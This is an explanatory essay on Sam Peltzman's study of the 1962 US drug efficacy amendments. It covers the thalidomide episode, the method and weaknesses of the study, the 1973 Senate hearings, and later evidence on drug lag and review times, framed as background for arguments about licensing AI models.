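# Peltzman's study of the 1962 drug amendments and its use in arguments about AI licensing

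## What the 1962 law changed and how approval rules can reduce innovation

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published a cost-benefit study of the Kefauver-Harris amendments, the 1962 law that required American drug makers to prove a new drug works before selling it. He concluded that the law had cut the flow of new drugs by about 60 percent and had cost consumers more than it saved them. Opponents of AI licensing, which would require developers to get government permission to train or release certain AI models, cite his result as a warning that licensing could do similar harm.

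*Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), a critique of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that decides which drugs may go on sale, calls Peltzman's paper the first serious cost-benefit study of the agency. Peltzman tried to measure the effect of making premarket approval stricter, not the effect of introducing it. Under premarket approval, nobody may sell a product until a regulator has agreed to its release, and the United States had had a version of this rule since 1938. Interpreting his study therefore requires knowing how the older system worked.

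### The 1938 system

Before 1938 the federal government could not stop a drug from going on sale. It could only prosecute sellers or seize their stock afterwards. In 1937 a Tennessee company sold Elixir Sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug dissolved in an untested solvent closely related to antifreeze. More than 100 people died, many of them children. *Part II* of the FDA's official history credits the outcry with pushing a stalled food and drug bill through Congress.

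The resulting Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act required the maker of a new drug to file an application with full reports of its safety tests, along with the formula, the manufacturing methods, samples and the proposed label. The application took effect on the sixtieth day after filing unless officials postponed that date, to at most 180 days after filing, or refused the application. They could refuse it after a hearing if the tests were inadequate or did not show that the drug was safe. The manufacturer therefore had to supply proof of safety but did not need the agency's explicit approval.

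The 1938 act covered only safety, but in practice the FDA could not ignore efficacy, which is whether a drug has the effect its maker claims. *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, David Seidman's 1977 essay on the fight over drug regulation, quotes an FDA commissioner explaining that a dictionary definition of safety would have taken insulin and nitroglycerin off the market. Officials therefore weighed benefit against danger for lifesaving drugs, but they could not demand evidence of benefit. According to a 1973 Supreme Court opinion reproduced by FindLaw, the FDA told the manufacturer of a drug called Lutrexin that its studies were too poorly controlled to support its claims and urged it not to promote the drug for threatened miscarriage, but let the application take effect anyway.

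Testing on people was regulated even more loosely. The act exempted drugs meant for investigation by qualified experts, and the FDA did not supervise those investigations. According to *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases, a company could freely give an experimental drug to qualified investigators as long as it was labeled experimental. Doctors had no legal duty to tell their patients that the drug was experimental.

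### Thalidomide

Thalidomide was a sedative from a German company that many pregnant women took for morning sickness. By 1960 it was on sale across much of the world, and that September its American licensee, Richardson-Merrell, applied to sell it as Kevadon. The FDA assigned the application to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had joined the agency a month earlier. She found the safety evidence closer to anecdote than to clinical research. Each time the sixty-day review period was about to end, she asked for more data. She did this for over a year, until doctors in Europe found that the drug was causing many children to be born with missing or shortened limbs. Tantibanchachai, in *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, puts the worldwide toll at more than ten thousand birth defects.

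Americans still took the drug despite Kelsey's refusal to approve it. Richardson-Merrell had distributed more than 2.5 million tablets to 1,200 physicians under the exemption for investigators. About 20,000 patients took them, including 624 reported as pregnant. The FDA eventually counted 17 affected births in the country. Seidman gives ten, but he counts only births to mothers who got the drug from American sources and took it in the first three months of pregnancy.

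Congress passed the 1962 amendments after thalidomide, a sedative that worked but was unsafe. An existing safety law had already kept the drug off the US market, yet the amendments are famous for requiring proof that drugs work.

The 1962 law took the form it did mostly because of the bill that was already available. Senator Estes Kefauver had opened hearings on the drug industry in 1959. In the FDA's 2012 article *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*, the agency's historian John Swann says that Kefauver was concerned at the time about high prices and extravagant advertising. His bill lacked support until thalidomide reached the newspapers in 1962. He then brought it back with new provisions, drafted by the FDA, to prevent a similar disaster. The price controls were dropped, according to the FDA exhibit *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*. Both houses passed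 the bill unanimously, and President Kennedy signed it on October 10.

An estimate of the 1962 amendments' benefits therefore cannot simply count thalidomide as a disaster they prevented. But the episode does not prove that the old rules were good enough, because under them the drug would have been approved automatically if the reviewer had let the deadline pass. Seidman attributes the American escape to luck and to a degree of dedication that no system should count on.

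### What changed in 1962

The best-known change concerns efficacy. U.S. Congress' *Drug Amendments of 1962* (1962) requires the government to refuse an application that lacks "substantial evidence" that the drug will do what its label claims, and defines that evidence as "adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical investigations", by qualified experts. FDA regulations later specified that such investigations need a written plan, a sound way of choosing subjects, steps to limit bias, a comparison group and a proper analysis. Uncontrolled studies could support a claim but could not establish it alone, and isolated case reports did not count. Before 1962, a doctor's conviction that a drug helped his patients was commonly accepted as evidence, but under the new standard it no longer was. The full standard is hard to meet, and a statistical consultant to the FDA told Seidman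 that every trial he examined would fail it if it were applied at its strictest.

The amendments also regulated human testing, a change directly linked to thalidomide. They let the government set conditions on the exemption for experimental drugs, including that the company first submit animal test results that justified trying the drug on people. Investigators had to supervise their patients, keep records, and obtain consent unless they judged that doing so was not feasible or was against the patient's interest. These rules led to the investigational new drug (IND) filing. A company now needed the agency's agreement to begin human trials and again to sell the drug.

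The 1962 law moved oversight of prescription drug advertising from the Federal Trade Commission to the FDA and required each advertisement to summarize the drug's side effects, contraindications and effectiveness. It barred the FDA from requiring advance approval of advertisements except in extraordinary circumstances. Summaries of the law tend to be imprecise about this. For example, *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, by the economists Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, lists "FDA approval of advertising claims" among the changes, which is broader than what the statute says. The FDA does review claims on the label before a drug is sold, because it must refuse an application if the proposed label is false or misleading. These rules are relevant to Peltzman's study because he counted lost information about new drugs among the costs of the law.

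Last, the law ended automatic approval. The agency now had 180 days to approve an application or offer the company a hearing, and the two sides could agree to extend that deadline. The company could not sell the drug until it was approved. Before the change, an overworked or hesitant reviewer could let an unexamined drug reach the public, whereas now the delay fell on the manufacturer and any patients who were waiting. Review times grew after 1962.

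Congress also applied the efficacy standard retroactively to drugs the FDA had cleared for safety alone since 1938. The FDA asked the National Academy of Sciences to make the first assessment, and the Academy assembled 180 specialists in 30 panels, according to *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*. The panels examined some 16,500 claims made for about 4,000 drugs. The Supreme Court's opinion reports that 70 percent of the claims lacked substantial evidence, and that the panels judged only 434 drugs effective for every use claimed.

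Those figures are the best evidence that the old market held a lot of unproven medicine, but counting products instead of claims gives a milder picture. Karst (2016), in *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings*, quotes the FDA telling a congressional committee that about 2,225 of the roughly 3,400 products reviewed, or about two in three, had proved effective for at least one use by 1984. A drug may also have worked even if a claim for it failed, because manufacturers had little reason before 1962 to run the kind of trial the panels were looking for.

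### How a testing rule can reduce the number of drugs

Critics of the amendments like to illustrate the burden with page counts from the drug company Parke-Davis, which Seidman quotes.

| Year | Product | Pages submitted |
|---|---|---|
| 1938 | an epinephrine preparation | 27 |
| 1948 | an expectorant | 73 |
| 1958 | another new drug | 430 |
| 1962 | Norlestrin, a contraceptive | 12,370 |
| 1968 | ketamine, an anesthetic | about 72,000 |

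The paperwork did grow, but the series is weak evidence about the 1962 law. It compares different drugs, and a contraceptive for healthy women raises questions that a cough medicine does not. The largest proportional increase, almost thirtyfold, also came between 1958 and 1962, and Congress did not change the law until October 1962. Paperwork had already grown sixteenfold between 1938 and 1958 under an unchanged approval standard. The new rules can more plausibly explain the further sixfold rise by 1968, but a single company's anesthetic is weak evidence even for that.

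The cost per drug is a better guide to what a company faces. Grabowski and colleagues cite an estimate that developing a new drug cost $1.2 million in 1962 and $11.5 million in 1972. In the 1950s about one in three compounds that entered human trials reached the market, but by the 1970s fewer than one in ten did. How much of this the law caused is disputed, but either change could lead a company to abandon a drug that would have worked. Suppose a compound would earn its maker $15 million if it reached the market. At odds of one in three, it is worth $5 million on average before trials begin, so the company will spend $3 million on testing. If testing costs $8 million instead, the company drops the project. It also drops the project if testing still costs $3 million but the odds fall to one in ten. Companies drop drugs for rare diseases first, because there are few buyers to spread the cost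 over.

### The two errors

A regulator can make a mistake by approving a bad drug or by blocking a good one. With the same evidence, a stricter standard means approving fewer bad drugs but blocking more good ones. Better evidence can reduce both mistakes, but gathering it takes time, during which patients go without the drug. Seidman quotes a spokesman for the American Medical Association who thought long trials of a valuable drug might lead to more deaths than precise knowledge of its side effects would prevent.

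People harmed by a dangerous drug are easier to identify than people harmed by the delay or loss of a good one. A child injured by thalidomide has a medical history and a mother who remembers taking the tablets. When someone dies of heart disease while a helpful drug is stuck in review, the death looks like any other death from heart disease. If the drug was never developed, even the manufacturer couldn't say whom it would have saved. An official who approves a dangerous drug can expect hearings and headlines, while one who delays a good drug mostly hears from the company. Kelsey deserved the medal she received for refusing to approve thalidomide, but a reviewer who quickly approved a good drug would probably not be honored for it.

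Most criticism of the FDA rests on this argument for its moral force, and as a point about incentives it seems sound. It doesn't show how large the hidden harm is, though. It also applies to lax approval, more than the people who use it usually admit. A patient who takes a harmless but useless pill instead of an effective treatment is harmed by lax approval, and is about as invisible as a patient waiting for a delayed drug. Much of the harm that an efficacy rule is meant to prevent is of this kind.

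### Lag, loss and the units of measurement

Approval rules can delay a good drug or prevent it from being developed at all. Drug lag is the delay between a drug's availability abroad, or its readiness for use, and its approval in the United States. Drug loss refers to drugs that nobody develops because approval has made them too expensive. If a drug would save 1,000 lives a year, a three-year lag results in 3,000 deaths it would have prevented. If the drug is never developed, 1,000 more people die each year until another treatment does the same job.

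Researchers can measure drug lag by comparing approval dates across countries, but drug loss leaves no record, so they have to estimate how many drugs would have appeared under the old rules. If a law added exactly two years to every drug's path to market and discouraged none, the yearly count of new drugs would fall to zero for two years and then return to its old level. A fixed delay therefore can't explain a count that stays low for a decade. The cause could be drug loss, steadily lengthening delays, or something unrelated to the law, such as a shortage of promising compounds.

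Researchers usually count new chemical entities (NCEs), which are drugs based on a single compound not previously marketed. If a company launches a new compound as a tablet, that is one NCE. If it later adds a syrup and a combination with aspirin, and a rival sells the same compound under another name, the count is still one. The measure filters out a lot of repackaging, but it gives a slightly different sleeping pill the same weight as the first drug for a fatal disease.

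Peltzman valued the drugs by consumer surplus, the value buyers place on a product beyond what they pay for it. Suppose a course of a new drug costs $40, and two patients buy it. One would have paid up to $100, so her surplus is $60. The other would have paid up to $70, for an apparent surplus of $30, but only because advertising oversold the drug. It is really worth $10 to him, so he loses $30. A rule that keeps the drug off the market saves him $30 and costs her $60, a net loss of $30. If the drug were worthless to both patients, the same rule would save them $80 in total.

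Patients rarely judge the value of prescription drugs themselves. Seidman points out that the doctor chooses the drug but neither pays for it nor takes it, and gets much of his information from the company that makes it. Buyers' apparent willingness to pay for a new drug therefore largely reflects what doctors believed about it, and Peltzman's estimate depends on how quickly those beliefs became accurate.

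## How Peltzman estimated the missing drugs and their value

Peltzman first had to estimate how many drugs the 1962 amendments had kept off the market. He counted the new drugs introduced each year and separated new chemical entities (NCEs) from new combinations and rebranded versions of old compounds. His averages for each period show a sudden drop.

| Period | NCEs per year | Other new drugs per year | All new drugs per year |
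|---|---|---|---|
| 1951–1954 | 39 | 303 | 342 |
| 1955–1958 | 42 | 352 | 394 |
| 1959–1962 | 44 | 239 | 283 |
| 1963–1966 | 17 | 120 | 137 |
| 1967–1970 | 15 | 69 | 84 |

NCEs averaged 42 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970, a fall of about 60 percent. Other accounts give slightly different averages for the earlier period, apparently because they cover different years. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* gives 40, while Green and Moore, in *Winter's Discontent*, a hostile 1973 article in the *Yale Law Journal*, take 43.5 from an earlier version of the study. The choice of average makes little difference to the result.

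According to an admiring summary in the July 1973 *Trends* column of Reason, a libertarian magazine, Peltzman also cited evidence that drugs took at least two years longer to develop. That delay alone could not have kept the number of new drugs low for eight years.

The number of other new drugs fell even further, by about two-thirds, but it had already dropped by a third between the late 1950s and the period ending in 1962. Something besides the amendments was therefore reducing the number of new combinations and copies. NCEs, on which Peltzman based his estimate, show no such early decline in these four-year averages. The FDA nevertheless objected in 1973 that innovation had started to decline before 1962. Seidman points out that Peltzman knew this and had dealt with it by modeling how companies respond to demand.

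### The forecast

A simple before-and-after comparison assumes that the old rate of innovation would have continued. Peltzman's model gave a reason to think it would have. In this model, which Grabowski and colleagues call a "demand pull" model, companies develop more medicines when the market for them grows, and the new drugs appear after a lag. Peltzman measured demand with figures such as the number of prescriptions filled outside hospitals and spending on doctors' services. According to *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm*, the most important of the model's three variables was the size of the prescription market two years earlier, because a new drug then took about two years to develop.

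He fitted the model to the years 1948 to 1962, then used it to estimate how many NCEs companies would have introduced after 1962 if they had kept responding to demand in the same way. Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, gives the estimate as 41 a year, compared with the 16 that appeared. Peltzman attributed the whole gap of 25 drugs a year to the amendments.

The forecast of 41 is almost the same as the old average of 42, so the model hardly changes the size of the estimate. It adds the argument that demand gave companies no reason to cut back. Peltzman fitted the model to the years before 1962, so its close match to those years is weaker evidence than the study's admirers suggest. A model with three variables can fit fifteen yearly observations quite well without capturing what drives them.

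A more serious weakness is that the model omits the supply of discoveries. Grabowski and colleagues object that Peltzman simply attributed the unexplained gap to regulation. The model would have produced the same gap if promising compounds had become scarcer or if companies had chosen to test more carefully.

Peltzman also compared the United States with Britain, a check that did not depend on the model. Mulligan reports that American NCEs fell by 54 percent relative to British ones. If both series cover the same years, the British count fell by only about a sixth while the American count fell by three-fifths. A worldwide shortage of good compounds should have affected both countries, so the comparison suggests that the cause was mostly American. The comparison can't show which part of the 1962 law was responsible, because the law changed several rules at once.

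### Whether the missing drugs were worth having

Congress wanted the law to eliminate ineffective drugs, so the law would have worked as intended if all 25 drugs missing each year were useless. Peltzman therefore needed to know how much money doctors and patients had been wasting on ineffective drugs before 1962.

Seidman describes how Peltzman tested the belief, held by supporters of the efficacy rule, that exaggerated claims led doctors to prescribe too much of a new drug at first. If the supporters were right, demand should have fallen as doctors saw the results. Peltzman used the market shares and prices of new and old drugs within each therapeutic category to estimate a demand curve for the new ones, meaning the amount that buyers would purchase at each price, both just after launch and four years later. The two curves were close together, so he concluded that doctors had wasted little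 on ineffective new drugs. The result was similar for drugs launched after 1962.

He also looked at expert ratings of drugs, which Grabowski and colleagues say came from hospitals, panels working for state public-assistance agencies, and the American Medical Association's Council on Drugs. The ratings suggested that fewer than 10 percent of new drugs were ineffective, both before and after the amendments. If the share was 10 percent in both periods, the market produced about 38 effective NCEs and 4 ineffective ones a year before the amendments, and about 14 and 2 after them. The amendments would then have kept two or three ineffective drugs a year from patients, along with more than twenty effective ones.

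Mulligan reports more mixed results from the medical association's ratings. Drugs the association called ineffective were more common before 1963, and they lost market share after launch, as expected if doctors were learning. But they made up a somewhat larger share of drug sales after the amendments than before.

If the law had mainly removed minor products, the new drugs that still reached the market should have sold better on average. Grabowski's 1976 review, *Drug Regulation and Innovation*, reports Peltzman's finding that the average NCE won about a tenth of one percent of all prescriptions in both periods. Separate figures from Grabowski and colleagues are consistent with this. The 233 NCEs introduced from 1957 to 1961 together took 20 percent of drug sales, or about 0.09 percent each. The 76 introduced from 1967 to 1971 took 5.5 percent, or about 0.07 percent each.

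Peltzman concluded that market penalties for sellers of ineffective drugs had already been large enough "to have left little room for improvement by a regulatory agency". This conclusion depends on the assumption that doctors can tell when a drug doesn't work. Seidman doubts that they learn much from experience without large controlled trials. Suppose seven in ten patients recover from an illness with or without treatment. A doctor who gives them all a useless pill will see seven in ten get better and will probably keep prescribing it. Demand for the pill will hold steady for four years, so Peltzman's test will record no waste.

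The expert ratings help with this problem, but less than they seem to. Under the stricter standard of the National Academy of Sciences review, about one in three products had not been shown to be effective for any use by 1984, more than three times Peltzman's upper figure. The comparison is loose, because the Academy reviewed products of every kind. Experts who rated drugs before good trials existed had to rely on much the same clinical impressions as everyone else, so their agreement with the market is weaker confirmation than an independent test of the drugs would have been.

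### The yearly sums

Seidman gives the results in round numbers. Consumers saved about $100 million a year by spending less on ineffective drugs. They lost $300 million to $400 million because there were fewer new drugs and less information about them. They lost another $50 million because fewer new products competed with the old ones, which kept prices higher. That leaves a net loss of $250 million to $350 million a year.

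Peltzman compared the net loss to a tax of 5 to 10 percent on drug purchases. Reason equates that percentage with a loss of $250 million to $500 million, which implies total purchases of about $5 billion. Seidman's itemized figures add up to 5 to 7 percent of that total, so they support only the lower half of Peltzman's range.

Either way, the costs were about four times the benefits. Later retellings have inflated this ratio. Randall Kroszner, an economist at Peltzman's business school, wrote in Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences* that the cost of delay exceeded any benefit "by orders of magnitude", which would mean at least a hundred to one.

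The estimate of lost surplus depends on the shape of the demand curve as well as on how many drugs were missing. Suppose a million patients buy a drug at $4 a course, and demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. The drug yields $2 million in consumer surplus if the last buyer would drop out at $8, and $4 million if the last buyer would drop out at $12. Sales at $4 are the same in both cases, so an economist has to infer the surplus from how purchases respond to price.

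The loss from reduced information is even more debatable. Peltzman found that early demand for new drugs was lower after 1962 than before. He attributed the drop to the new limits on manufacturers' claims and counted it as a loss, reasoning that better-informed doctors would have prescribed more. This reasoning depended on his earlier test, which had suggested that doctors were not overprescribing new drugs before 1962. If sales talk had inflated demand before the law, then the drop was a benefit that he wrongly counted as a loss. The economist Stanley Lebergott suggested to a Senate subcommittee in 1973 that demand had fallen for another reason, because thalidomide itself had made doctors warier of new drugs.

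Peltzman's test for waste leads him to estimate a small benefit from the efficacy rule and to count the fall in demand as a cost. If doctors were slow to recognize useless drugs, both figures are biased against the law. This bias need not reverse the result, since much of the loss comes from the drop in the number of drugs, but it would make the four-to-one ratio hard to rely on.

### Disasters and delayed cures

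None of these sums includes safety. Peltzman tried separately to weigh the disasters that stricter testing might prevent against the cures it might delay. According to Reason, he valued preventing a thalidomide-type disaster at about $100 million. His example of a major advance was streptomycin, the first antibiotic to work against tuberculosis, and he estimated that delaying such a drug by two years would cost about $1 billion. He argued that such a delay was at least as likely as a prevented disaster. On his figures, the additional testing would have to prevent ten disasters to offset the delay of one such drug.

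Seidman calls this part highly speculative. Nobody knew how many disasters would have happened under the old rules, which great advances were coming, how long the new rules would delay them, or what dollar value to put on death and disease. The estimated cost also depends heavily on the choice of streptomycin as the example. Streptomycin was among the most valuable drugs of the century, and a regulator might well approve such a drug quickly. Using a moderately useful new drug instead would have given a much smaller cost.

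According to Seidman, Peltzman thought the safest conclusion was that the amendments had so far neither improved safety significantly nor held back any extraordinary advance. He did not put a yearly figure on safety. He argued that in the future the country would probably be better off accepting a higher risk of disasters in return for getting major advances sooner.

### Friedman's column and the Nelson hearings

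Most people first heard of the study from Milton Friedman, the best-known free-market economist of the time. On January 8, 1973, months before the journal version appeared, he argued in his *Newsweek* column that the FDA should be abolished. Readers in the drug industry wrote to agree that the agency was holding back new medicines, but most wanted to reform it. Friedman replied in February that wanting an FDA that behaved differently was like wanting a cat that barked, because political pressures shape how an agency acts regardless of who runs it.

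Peltzman had measured only the effect of making approval stricter, so abolition went well beyond his findings. Seidman describes Peltzman as favoring repeal of the 1962 amendments, which would have left the 1938 safety review in place.

Friedman also blurred the distinction between Peltzman's findings on safety and on efficacy. American Experiment's *Milton Friedman on the FDA* reprints a passage from his 1980 book *Free to Choose* in which he asks whether preventing a series of thalidomides might justify the cost of regulation. He answers that Peltzman found the evidence "unambiguous" and supports this with a remark Peltzman made about market penalties for *ineffective* drugs. That remark came from the work on waste, and Peltzman had been much less certain about dangerous drugs.

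Partly in response to the column, Senator Gaylord Nelson's Subcommittee on Monopoly held five days of hearings in February and March 1973. Its staff saw them as a chance to refute critics of the amendments, especially Friedman. Nelson invited the critics to document their charges "or withdraw them". FDA officials testified first, and Peltzman appeared on the last day.

Nelson repeatedly told Peltzman to name one significant drug available in Britain but not in the United States. Peltzman replied that he was not a pharmacologist, and that his estimate depended as much on drugs nobody had developed as on drugs sold only abroad. He did mention practolol and oxprenolol, two heart drugs on sale in Britain. Nelson told him that without proof of valuable missing drugs his study was "totally useless".

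Nelson was asking Peltzman to name the missing drugs, but Peltzman's main argument was about drugs that were never invented, which nobody could name. The question was fair for drugs already on sale abroad, though at the time Peltzman could offer little beyond practolol, oxprenolol and some unpublished work by the pharmacologist William Wardell. Henry Simmons, who ran the FDA's Bureau of Drugs, testified that he knew of no important foreign drug without a good American alternative that was "known to be safe and effective". As Seidman observes, this was close to circular, because the FDA would hardly regard a drug as known to be safe and effective until it had enough evidence to approve it. The American alternative to practolol and oxprenolol was propranolol, which some patients with asthma or heart failure could not take. Doctors in Britain later discovered further side effects of the two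 missing drugs, so their absence also had some benefit.

In September 1974 Simmons's successor, Richard Crout, told Senator Edward Kennedy that the FDA would modify its claim that Americans were missing nothing. He acknowledged that some drugs sold only abroad offered potential gains in effectiveness, safety and convenience. He also said that the law's standards made any lag in important drugs inevitable, although he opposed repealing them.

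The FDA objected in principle to the safety estimate, testifying that it did not know "how to put a dollar value on a human life" or on a child born without arms or legs. The discomfort is understandable, but refusing to use dollars doesn't remove the choice. Lebergott told the same subcommittee that it was choosing "one set of deaths and suffering and illness and cost against another". FDA officials could have compared lives with lives instead of using dollars, but they saw no need to because they denied that regulation had kept any valuable drug from patients. They then asserted that the system's benefits far outweighed its risks, without having measured either.

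Nelson's other objection was stronger. He asked whether Peltzman believed that market demand determines a drug's scientific value. Peltzman said no, but he did believe the converse, that if a drug is a real advance, somebody ought to be buying it. That is reasonable, but his calculation needs a stronger claim. To value the missing drugs by consumer surplus, he had to assume that a drug is worth roughly what doctors are willing to have their patients pay for it. Nelson replied with the example of a drug that doctors prescribed often but that most experts thought they should hardly use.

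One example cannot show that doctors were wrong about new drugs in general, and the expert ratings gave Peltzman some support. Seidman also points out that if the problem is bad prescribing, as Nelson argues, keeping new drugs from all doctors is an indirect remedy that does nothing about the misuse of drugs already on sale.

The hearings did not settle the technical questions. In 1975, McGuire, Nelson and Spavins published *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, a comment on Peltzman's study, in the same journal as the study. The *Economic Report of the President* that year cited Peltzman's paper in concluding that existing laws were "imposing significant costs on the economy" (quoted by Mulligan). But an economist on the staff of a federal panel reviewing drug regulation told the panel that the available evidence did not allow a firm judgment about whether the amendments had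 left consumers better or worse off.

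## Whether the law caused the decline, and what later research found

Peltzman's demand model left out the supply of discoveries, so it counted anything else that made new drugs scarcer after 1962 as an effect of regulation. Gieringer (1985), in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, calls this perhaps the most important criticism of the study, even though he agrees that approval probably does more harm than good. He points out that the slowdown in new drugs began some months before the amendments took effect and that other countries had a similar slowdown.

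### Rival explanations

FDA officials first responded by telling Congress in 1973 that the flow of "truly important, significant, and unique" drugs had held steady for 22 years, which would mean the law had reduced only the number of minor drugs. But medical experts did not agree on which drugs were important. Grabowski and colleagues report that most academic lists of important drugs show a marked decline, as does at least one earlier FDA ranking. According to Seidman, Peltzman replied that an unpublished version of the FDA's list showed a statistically significant shift.

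The FDA then argued that the decline was real but had a different cause. Under the research depletion hypothesis, new drugs became rarer because scientists had already made the easier discoveries. Commissioner Alexander Schmidt said that many important groups, such as antibiotics and tranquilizers, already contained plenty of similar drugs. He noted that approvals had also fallen in England, France and Germany. Skeptics answered that heavy government spending on basic research should have been creating new opportunities.

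The European figures also depended partly on what happened in America. Before 1962 American companies usually launched their drugs at home before launching them abroad, so a law that delayed the American launch could delay the British one too. Grabowski and colleagues found that a drop in American discoveries was a major reason for the fall in new drugs in Britain. If the 1962 law caused some of that drop, Peltzman's comparison with British totals understated the law's effect.

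Caution after thalidomide is harder to rule out as a cause, because the scare and the law came within months of each other. Lebergott thought thalidomide had made doctors warier, and argued that it had made companies more careful too. Leading firms, he said, were now less willing to risk their name and whole product line on a new drug, and companies would have pursued fewer adventurous drugs even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing". Pettinga, a scientist at the drug company Eli Lilly, said that toxicologists had developed better and more expensive ways to detect birth defects and other harms, and that companies would have used many of them even without the law, to avoid lawsuits and lost goodwill.

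Researchers could not easily separate these causes using American data alone. But depletion, the thalidomide scare and better toxicology should all have affected Britain too, where thalidomide had actually been on sale.

### Drugs on sale in Britain

Wardell, the pharmacologist whose unpublished work Peltzman had mentioned at the Nelson hearings, sorted the drugs introduced between 1962 and 1971 by whether they were available only in the United States, only in Britain, or in both. The United States was well behind Britain. He then reviewed the medical evidence on most of these drugs and surveyed doctors in both countries. British doctors considered the drugs important. American doctors mostly hadn't heard of them, but those who had generally wanted them. Wardell judged that side effects had done little harm in Britain, and that the United States had lost more than it gained by being more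 cautious.

A drug on sale in London had already been discovered, so research depletion cannot explain why it was missing in New York. Wardell's comparison is therefore good evidence of drug lag, though not of drug loss. Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, later found a lag in the reviews themselves. Gieringer reports that the office found approval took 6 to 18 months less in four of the five foreign countries it studied than in the United States.

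The lag was much longer for heart drugs than for antibiotics. Grabowski and colleagues suggest that this is because efficacy is easier to prove for an antibiotic, which seems right. FDA staff also told Seidman that one official who deeply distrusted drug companies had the power to block heart drugs. The agency approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972. Managers started clearing such bottlenecks in 1970. By September 1974, when the FDA withdrew its denial of a lag, Wardell testified that the agency had "improved markedly". Congress had not relaxed the efficacy rule, so some of the lag must have come from the way officials applied it.

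Clearing the bottlenecks was also controversial. A federal inquiry reported in 1977 that FDA managers had used improper and sometimes unlawful methods to sideline reviewers they considered too adversarial. The inquiry did not judge whether the resulting policy change was good or bad.

### Britain as a control

The economist Martin Baily had tried in 1972 to separate regulation from depletion using American data. He studied R&D productivity, the number of NCEs produced per dollar of research spending. His equation for 1954 to 1969 was:

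log(N/E) = 4.708 − 1.337D − 0.03854P

Here N is the number of NCEs that American companies discovered and introduced in a year, and E is their research spending about five years earlier, adjusted for inflation. D stands for regulation and switches from 0 to 1 in 1962. P stands for depletion and is the average number of new drugs introduced per year over a seven-year period that ended seven years earlier. The coefficient on D implies that regulation made each new drug about 3.8 times as expensive. The coefficient on P implies that when more drugs had been introduced in the past, companies made fewer discoveries per dollar later.

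When Grabowski and colleagues extended the data to 1974, the depletion coefficient fell to less than a tenth of its earlier size and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. This was probably because by the early 1970s Baily's average had begun to include the years after 1962, when few new drugs appeared. His measure therefore implied that opportunities were recovering while actual productivity kept falling, which is stronger evidence against the measure than against depletion. The regulation coefficient grew to 2.26, which would mean that the law had raised costs more than ninefold. Without a working measure of depletion, the regulation variable, D, was picking up everything that had changed since 1961, much as Peltzman's unexplained gap did.

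Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain instead. Until 1963, British companies only had to register a new drug. Britain then introduced safety reviews before sale but did not require formal proof of efficacy until 1971. In the 1960s, British companies therefore had the same scientific knowledge as American companies and faced the same thalidomide scare, but under lighter rules.

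| Period | United States: NCEs per $1 million of research | Britain: NCEs per $1 million of research |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

From 1960–61 to 1966–70, the number of new drugs discovered per dollar of research spending, in constant 1963 dollars, fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If worldwide causes account for the threefold fall, some cause specific to the United States roughly doubled the cost of a new drug there. After 1970, productivity fell faster in Britain than in the United States, just as Britain began to require proof of efficacy.

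For a more careful estimate, they assumed that without the 1962 amendments American productivity would have declined after 1960 at the British rate of 15 percent a year. The extra American drop implied that the law had multiplied the cost per drug by 2.3. They also tried measuring the strictness of regulation by the FDA's average approval time, which by their admittedly crude estimates rose from 7 months before 1962 to 14 months in 1964 and 27 months from 1967 on. This version gave a factor of about 1.9. Across all versions the factor ranged from 1.8 to 2.3, which they describe as more than a third of the total rise in cost. That share makes sense on a logarithmic scale, where a doubling is 39 percent of a sixfold increase.

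Peltzman attributed "all" of the decline to the law, but he measured the number of new drugs, while Grabowski and colleagues measured the cost of each one. A rough calculation connects the two. About 16 NCEs a year appeared after 1962. If the cost of each had been lower by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3 and companies had spent the same amount on research, there would have been 29 to 37 a year. Regulation would then explain 13 to 21 of the 25 drugs a year that Peltzman thought were missing.

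The true loss could be larger, because the law may also have discouraged research spending. Grabowski and colleagues cite an estimate that the pretax return on drug research fell from 22.8 percent in the early 1960s to 6.6 percent for drugs introduced between 1966 and 1972, which would have given companies good reason to cut back.

The British comparison has its own biases. Grabowski and colleagues deliberately treated all of Britain's decline as unrelated to regulation. This understates the effect of the American law if Britain's 1963 safety reviews slowed its companies down, or if those companies did extra testing to sell in the United States. Grabowski and colleagues looked for a sudden British drop around 1963 and found none that was statistically significant.

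Other errors could exaggerate the law's effect. The British figures include only two years before 1962, and the method assumes that depletion affected laboratories in both countries equally. If American companies had relied more on easy variations of known compounds, they would have run out of ideas sooner, and the estimate of the law's effect would have included the resulting decline.

Steven Wiggins avoided the problem of comparing the years before and after 1962 by using only data from the 1970s. According to Gieringer, Wiggins concluded that regulation reduced new drug introductions by 60 percent. That supports the view that regulation had a large effect, but it cannot show how much of the drop in the early 1960s came from the amendments.

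### Faster review under the same rule

Later reforms shortened the FDA's reviews but left the efficacy rule in place, so review times and the rule can be considered separately. After congressional hearings in 1979, the agency set up a fast track for important drugs. Gieringer says this and other reforms cut approval times for these drugs by as much as 40 percent, to an average of 19 months. One fast-track drug, the arthritis treatment Oraflex, poisoned 61 British and 11 American patients, and its maker had to withdraw it in 1982.

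A larger change came with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, under which companies pay fees and the FDA commits to meeting performance goals. In *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, says reviews averaged more than 29 months when the act passed. The median is now 12 months for standard applications and 8 for priority ones. In 1992, 70 percent of new medicines were first approved abroad, while about 70 percent are now first approved in the United States. The Chamber credits the fee program alone, but a before-and-after comparison can't show that the program caused all of the improvement. The improvement did, however, happen while an efficacy requirement was in force. Mulligan cites a 2008 study in which the economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues found that the 1992 reforms benefited consumers and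 raised the return on innovation, with minimal loss of safety.

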